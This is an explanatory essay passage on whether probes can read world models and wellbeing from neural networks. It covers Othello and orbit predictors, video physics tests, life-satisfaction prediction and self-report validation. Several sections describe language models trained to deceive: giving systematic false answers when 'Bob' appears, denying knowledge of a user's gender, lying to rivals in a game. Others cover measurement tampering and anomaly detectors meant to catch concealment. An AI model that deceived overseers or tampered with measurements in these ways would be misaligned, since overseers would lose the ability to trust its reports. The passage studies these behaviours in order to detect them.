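The score may also reflect the input. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing each score with a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the accuracy someone could reach from a simple description of the input, without the network. The ceiling is the best accuracy anyone could reach with the full input.

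share recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg tested a model of gene activity on several sets of cells. On one set, a probe reached an R² of 0.81, but a simple measure of data quality reached 0.60 by itself, so the probe recovered 57% of the remaining gap. On another set, the probe reached 0.57 and the data-quality measure 0.13, so the probe recovered 52%. The model therefore did about equally well on both sets, despite the large difference in raw scores.

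A probe has little room to show anything when the ceiling, the accuracy of the best possible predictor, is close to the floor, the accuracy of a simple rule. If Alice hides her grief so well that the video shows no trace of it, the ceiling drops to the floor, and no probe of a video model can find the grief. At a funeral, the floor rises, and the rule "everyone here is sad" might be almost as accurate as the best possible predictor.

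A probe may recover information that the network doesn't use to make its predictions. This is one of the weaknesses that have made researchers cautious about probes since Belinkov (2021) reviewed the method in *Probing Classifiers*. To test whether the network uses the information, researchers can change the activity that the probe reads and see whether the outputs change to match.

### A board the model never saw

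The best-known test of whether prediction alone produces a picture of the world uses the game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board, and each move flips the opposing discs that it encloses in a line. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, without giving it the rules or a board.

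Nonlinear probes recovered the full board from the model's activity. The researchers then edited that activity so that the probes decoded a different board, and the model predicted moves that were legal on that board. This is good evidence that the model used the information. It was less clear how much of the board the probes had computed rather than read from the activity, a concern that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) repeats in its account of the experiment.

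Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that a linear probe was enough if it labelled the discs "mine" and "yours" from the point of view of the player about to move. Garg's floors, the scores of a method that knew who had placed each disc but ignored all flips, show how much the labels matter. With black and white labels, the floor was 80% of squares and a linear probe got 74%, so the probe gave no evidence that the model tracked flips. With "mine" and "yours", the floor was 81% and the linear probe got 99%.

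The relative labels suit the task because the rules are the same for both colours. But a researcher who used linear probes only for black and white would have found no sign that the model tracked flips. Similarly, a model of people might sort moods by a distinction that helps it predict behaviour, such as whether someone is about to leave the room. A linear probe for "happy" could then miss the information about mood that the model contains.

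Even when probes can read the board from a model, the model may also not rely on it when learning something new. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, retrained Othello models on many small tasks in which the right answer depended only on the board. A model that uses the board to generalise should give the same answer for two lists of moves that lead to the same position, and often different answers for different positions.

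On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer (the network design behind most language models) scored 0.70 on the first measure after learning Othello and 0.71 without learning it. On the second measure, learning Othello lowered its score from 0.84 to 0.62. The models tended to merge positions that allow the same next moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained them to output the board itself, the boards often contained errors but still allowed exactly the right moves. Their earlier training had rewarded them only for legal moves. A model that has to predict only what Alice does could likewise merge two moods that lead her to do the same things.

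### Accurate orbits without gravity

Vafa and colleagues' main experiment used planets. Johannes Kepler described their orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict where they would go. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that depends on the masses m₁ and m₂ of the two bodies and the distance r between them:

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

Researchers simulated ten million solar systems with Newton's laws and trained a transformer to predict each planet's next position. On new solar systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further to output the force on each planet, and searched for the formula that best fit the forces it predicted.

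Repeating the search on five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. In one sample, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass and not on distance. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered the correct law every time. The transformer had therefore learned to predict almost perfectly without organising its knowledge around forces.

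In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to the format of the data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each axis into 7,000 bins, and the transformer started with no information about which bins were neighbours. Even after training, a linear fit predicting position from its codes for the bins had an R² of only 0.86. Without accurate positions, it could hardly calculate distances or the forces that depend on them.

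Liu and colleagues entered the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training, which stopped small errors from building up. Forces still didn't emerge precisely until they limited how far back the model could look:

| Past positions the model could use | R² of a linear probe for force | R² of a linear probe for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

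A model given two positions has to work out the next step from the present motion, as Newton's theory does, while a model given a hundred can fit an ellipse and continue the curve. The model given a hundred made more accurate long-range predictions, because a curve through many points is less sensitive to noise.

The two networks had the same task, but different quantities were easiest to read from each. This complicates the hope behind natural latents that different learners will reach the same concepts. The difference was only one of degree, since each network also contained most of the other's information, but designers who chose the better predictor would have recovered the forces less precisely. In a model of people, Alice's routine might play the role of the ellipse. If she hums every morning whatever her mood, a model can predict the humming well from the time of day, without a precise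 variable for how she feels.

*General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of simple goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random and see only part of their surroundings. An outsider can approximately reconstruct the model by asking the agent to pursue various goals and watching what it does.

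The orbit predictor has only one task, so it isn't such an agent and the results don't conflict. The theorems guarantee that a capable agent contains information about what its actions lead to, but not that a simple probe could find a variable for whether someone is content, which a planner's designers need.

### A few millimetres from the edge of a table

Video models have a harder task than the orbit predictor because they must work out where things are from pictures. *The Flip Test* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 video models pairs of almost identical pictures with opposite outcomes. In one pair, a box sits slightly before the point where it would fall off a table in one picture, and slightly past it in the other. Each model generates a video of what happens next from each picture, and solves the pair only if both videos show the right outcome.

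Random guessing would solve 25% of the pairs, and a model that always predicted the same outcome for both pictures in a pair would solve none. The best model averaged 18.3%. On real scenes it reached 31.3%, but on simulated ones no model got above 5.3%. A video also failed if it was unclear or if the two AI judges disagreed about what it showed.

A second test checked whether the models reacted to the edge or to any change in the picture. It used four evenly spaced positions, with the edge between the second and third. The video models changed their predicted outcome about as often when a step stayed on one side of the edge as when it crossed. A vision-language model, which answered in words, changed its answer on 61% of the steps across the edge and on 15% of the others, so the pictures contained the information that the video models failed to use.

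When the researchers told the best video model what would happen, it solved 73.7% of the pairs. Most of its failures without this help came from not working out the outcome, and the rest from not drawing it. Either kind of failure would be enough to make a planner's extraction function give a wrong answer. An h that detected every injured person in a video would still return no injuries if the video wrongly showed the shelf staying up.

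These tests look only at the finished videos, while *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) probes the internal activity of several video models, including a V-JEPA model. On one benchmark, linear probes recovered little about the physics, while probes that could combine information over time recovered much more. The difference was smaller on another benchmark. The stronger probes may have found information that the models already held in a complicated form, but Hewitt and Liang's warning applies, since a probe that can track motion may be working out some of the physics itself.

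### True answers behind false outputs

Probes would be most valuable when a model's own answers are false. To create such cases, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained 96 models to answer correctly when a question contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". In the addition task, the "Bob" error was to add one to the first digit of the sum, so 21 + 34 became 65.

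The researchers trained probes only on easy questions with truthful answers, then tested them on hard questions containing "Bob". In training, the right answer was also the answer the model would give. A probe could therefore learn to detect either one, much as training answers fit both a direct translator and a human simulator.

The best type of probe reached an average AUROC of 0.79 on the hard "Bob" questions. This is about three quarters of the way from 0.53, the score of a probe for Bob's answers when used to measure the truth, to 0.87, the score of a probe for the truth in truthful contexts. Probes on the network's middle layers usually matched the truth, but those on later layers sometimes matched its false output.

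The test is somewhat artificial because the models had learned to answer correctly in one context and incorrectly in another, so the correct answer was likely to be somewhere inside them. The probes did slightly worse when Mallen and colleagues changed all of the network's weights to produce the errors instead of making a small adjustment.

In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023), Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues came closer to the example of the diamond in the vault. They trained models to predict several measurements of an outcome, which correspond to the cameras and sensors. The methods under test were trained only on cases where the measurements were accurate, then tested on detecting whether the outcome had really happened in cases where the measurements might be wrong. Mallen and colleagues point out that this training didn't teach the models the true outcome. A method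 could therefore fail because the model had never worked out the outcome. Roger and colleagues left to later work the training of an AI that acts in the situation and might do the tampering.

Mallen and colleagues also tried anomaly detectors, which learn what normal activity looks like and need no examples of false answers. Their detectors separated "Bob" questions from truthful ones with an average AUROC of up to 0.95. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested a wider range of detectors and models in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* and found no detector that worked on every model and task.

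Sometimes a fact can be elicited from a model without examining its internals. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to act on a fact while denying that they knew it. One model tailored its replies to a female user but denied knowing her gender when asked. In every setting, the most effective way to elicit the fact was to write the first few words of the model's reply and let it continue. *Split Personality Training* (2026) instead trains a second persona within the model to report what the first leaves out, which makes the second persona a kind of reporter in ARC's sense.

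In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked how much a probe adds to what a model's outputs already reveal. They gave a small language model 1,200 logical conclusions, half of them valid, and its output was "YES" for every one. A linear probe on the model's activity distinguished valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96.

A language model computes a score for each possible answer before it gives one. The difference between the model's scores for "YES" and "NO" was larger for valid conclusions, and this difference alone separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.89. The model always answered "YES" because the difference was positive even for invalid conclusions. Changing the difference required for a "YES" raised accuracy from 50% to 81% without access to the model's inner workings. In a larger model of the same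 family, the probe's advantage over the scores shrank to 0.008.

The comparison can also show that the model lacks the knowledge. Villuri and colleagues gave the small model a list of moves on a grid and asked whether they led to a certain square. On long paths the scores reached 0.54 and the probe 0.58, both close to chance, so the model had probably not worked out the answer in any form that a simple probe could read. An overseer needs to distinguish this case from concealment, because better probes help only with concealment.

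### When the truth and the expected answer coincide

The ambiguity in Mallen and colleagues' training cases can make a probe fail completely. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) trained language models on a game in which each prompt states a secret number, 0 or 1. The model earns a reward for telling an ally the right number or a rival the wrong one.

| Who asks | Secret number | Answer the game rewards |
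|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

In the ally rows, the secret number and the rewarded answer are identical, so a probe trained on one is also trained on the other, and these rows can't be used to tell which it has learned to detect. In the rival rows, the two are opposites, so the probe's AUROCs for them must add up to 1.

In one model that always lied to rivals, a probe trained on allies had an AUROC of 0.006 for the secret number when a rival asked. A probe trained on both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the same activity. The number was therefore present in the activity, and the first probe had followed the rewarded answer instead. Seen alone, the first result could be mistaken for evidence that the model had learned to hide the truth.

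In the models Jayabahu examined layer by layer, probes trained only on allies read the number perfectly from earlier layers and went wrong in later ones, as Mallen and colleagues' probes sometimes did. But accuracy on truthful cases doesn't show whether a probe has gone wrong. In another experiment, two probes were both perfect when an ally asked, but one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986 when a rival asked.

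The prompt states the number, so the successful probe may have found a stored copy of it. The probe also had about twice as many training examples. The larger obstacle is that it needed cases in which the model lied and the researcher knew the truth. Nobody has such cases for the perfect false signal in ARC's vault.

### A reward inside the simulator

A planner acts on readings of predicted states, so those must be correct as well as readings of the present. Dreamer 4, which Hafner and colleagues trained to get diamonds in Minecraft from recordings alone, is the clearest success of attaching a reward to a learned simulator. It outperformed an earlier OpenAI agent that also learned from recordings, while using a hundredth of the data. Agents that learned to copy human players also did better when they started from the internal representation of Dreamer 4's world model than when they started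 from scratch or from a general vision-language model.

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that an earlier Dreamer collected diamonds, but it learned by playing the real game for up to 100 million steps. If its simulator made a plan look better than it was, the next attempt in the game could expose the error. Dreamer 4 couldn't test its plans in the game during training, yet it also collected diamonds, which suggests that a simulator learned from recordings can be accurate enough for a long task.

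Minecraft also records when a player picks up a diamond, so the reward can be learned from definite labels. Recordings of people's lives contain no comparable label for wellbeing. Dreamer 4 therefore shows that a planner can pursue a reward inside a learned simulator once someone knows how to recognise the goal, but it doesn't show how to recognise a life that is going well.

A high reward doesn't prove that a simulator is accurate either. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, tested three types of world model, including the earlier Dreamer, on simple tasks such as balancing a pole on a moving cart. They started each model from the same point as a real episode, gave it the same actions and had it predict its internal states without new observations. They then compared those predictions with the states the model formed when given the real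 observations.

The two types of model that learn from reward could get high rewards while predicting poorly, even a few steps ahead. On the pole task, predictions from models that learned from images became visibly wrong within 30 steps, or 0.6 seconds of simulated time. Probes read positions from the internal states quite accurately, but speeds less so. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that the parts of the agent that choose actions may make up for errors in its simulator. The third type learned without a reward and had to plan with its predictions, which weren't accurate enough for it to do well.

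In another demonstration, they gave a planner the exact state of the pole and cart but added errors to its predictions of the next state. Probes still read the states perfectly, but the planner's reward fell. A probe for contentment could likewise fail inside a planner, as Jia and colleagues' scorer failed on predicted outcomes. Designers would need to test h on predictions whose outcomes they later observe.

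The three tasks are deliberately simple, and Dreamer 4, which wasn't tested, might predict more faithfully than the models that were. The reward it earns in Minecraft wouldn't show whether it does. Similarly, if a planner had trained its simulator to produce high wellbeing scores, a high score wouldn't show that the simulator predicts faithfully.

### Faces and life satisfaction

Researchers have tested whether models can recognise signs of wellbeing, mostly from faces, text and survey answers. The 2022 HappyFaces benchmark, the test Armstrong described, tests whether a classifier can tell smiling faces from written words after seeing them only together. Both are only signs of happiness, since a person can smile without feeling happy.

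Larger tests of emotion recognition have the same limit. *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests 11 models on 2,052 photographs of 171 people who posed six expressions, such as anger and happiness. The correct answer is the posed expression, so a model that detected real feelings would lose marks whenever a bored person posed as happy.

The paper also compares two methods. The first asks the model to name the expression, and the second asks about each expression separately and compares the probabilities the model gives to "yes". The second method raised average accuracy on the photographs by 3 percentage points, though it lowered accuracy for two models. As in Villuri and colleagues' logic test, a model's probabilities can contain information that is missing from its answer.

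Probes of language models face a different difficulty, because the text itself can reveal the attribute being probed. Garg re-examined probes that read a user's age, gender, education and social status from a chatbot's internal activity with 94 to 98% accuracy. A simple classifier that counted short sequences of words or characters in the conversation reached 92 to 98%. The conversations had been role-played to reveal these attributes, so the probes couldn't establish whether the chatbot represented them internally.

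A probe for a user's mood would have the same problem if its training conversations contained lines such as "I feel awful today". A better test would use conversations in which mood affects what people say but is harder to read from their words, and would report the floor. Someone would still need to know the mood from another source.

Researchers have mostly used surveys to study wellbeing over longer periods. *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025) uses World Values Survey data on 1,000 people from each of 64 countries. Four language models received a short profile of each person, including age, education, work and health, and predicted how the person would rate their life satisfaction on a scale up to 10. The predictions were more accurate in some countries than in others.

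Because of this variation, using one model to score outcomes for everyone is risky. If the model learned what affects life satisfaction mainly from people in some countries, a planner that relies on it may misjudge what would help people elsewhere.

*Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (2026) repeats this kind of test with six newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The models largely reproduced the differences between social and economic groups, but their predictions varied much less from person to person than the real answers did.

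For a planner, this compression could matter more than the average error. Suppose Ana would rate her life 2 and Ben would rate his 8, but the model predicts 5 and 7. One plan would raise Ana's rating to 4 and another would raise Ben's to 10, so each adds the same amount to the true total. If V gives priority to anyone below 4, the first plan should score much higher, but the model predicts ratings above 4 for both people, so the priority never applies.

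Accuracy can hide the same fault. *Predicting life satisfaction using machine learning and explainable AI*, a 2025 paper, reports 93.8% accuracy on a Danish government survey of 19,000 people. Its macro F1 score, which gives small groups as much weight as large ones, was only 73%. If 93% of the people in a survey were satisfied, a program that always answered "satisfied" would be right 93% of the time. Its macro F1 score would be about 48%, because it would miss everyone who was not satisfied, the people a planner would most need to find.

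The survey tests also give the models a lot of help. The profiles in the 64-country test include how free people feel and how they rate their own health. A model that predicts satisfaction from these is partly predicting one self-report from others, and an ordinary statistical formula might do nearly as well. The model also gets this information in a written profile, whereas an extraction function would have to find the person, her health and her sense of freedom in the simulator's state before it could make the same prediction.

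### What self-reports can validate

A survey answer can confirm that a model predicted what someone would say. It is also evidence of how that person feels, since people usually have some idea of their own feelings and often have no reason to lie. Survey answers are most useful for comparing large groups, where one person's bad morning or careless reply makes little difference.

Researchers can't use honest answers to distinguish a variable for how Alice feels from a variable for what she will say about it, however many answers they collect. The two variables give the same labels when she is honest, just as the secret number and the rewarded answer are the same when an ally asks.

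Researchers could tell some of the alternatives apart by collecting more than one kind of report. Suppose 1,000 employees say how they are, first to their manager and then in an anonymous diary. If 900 give the same answer both times and 100 tell only the diary that they are miserable, a probe trained on all the diary entries will no longer just predict what people tell their managers. The same remedy worked in Jayabahu's game. But the diary is also a report, and some people deceive themselves or describe their feelings badly.

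Signs that are harder to control than self-reports, such as sleep or stress hormones, could provide a further check. They aren't fully independent of self-reports, though, because researchers have learned what they mean largely by comparing them with what people say. They are more convincing when several agree and contradict the self-report, as when Alice says she is fine but sleeps badly, eats little and avoids her friends.

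Some people, including infants and patients in a coma, can't give reports. Applying to these people a probe trained on adults who can speak requires a bridging hypothesis that they can't confirm with their own answers.

Life satisfaction is also only one measure of how a life goes. Someone can be in pain most days and still rate her life highly because she is proud of her children. A hedonist would want reports of how she feels from moment to moment, and might give the overall rating little weight. A user of Nozick's experience machine would probably report great satisfaction, and a model could predict that report correctly. Desire theorists and objective list theorists could still deny that her life was going well.
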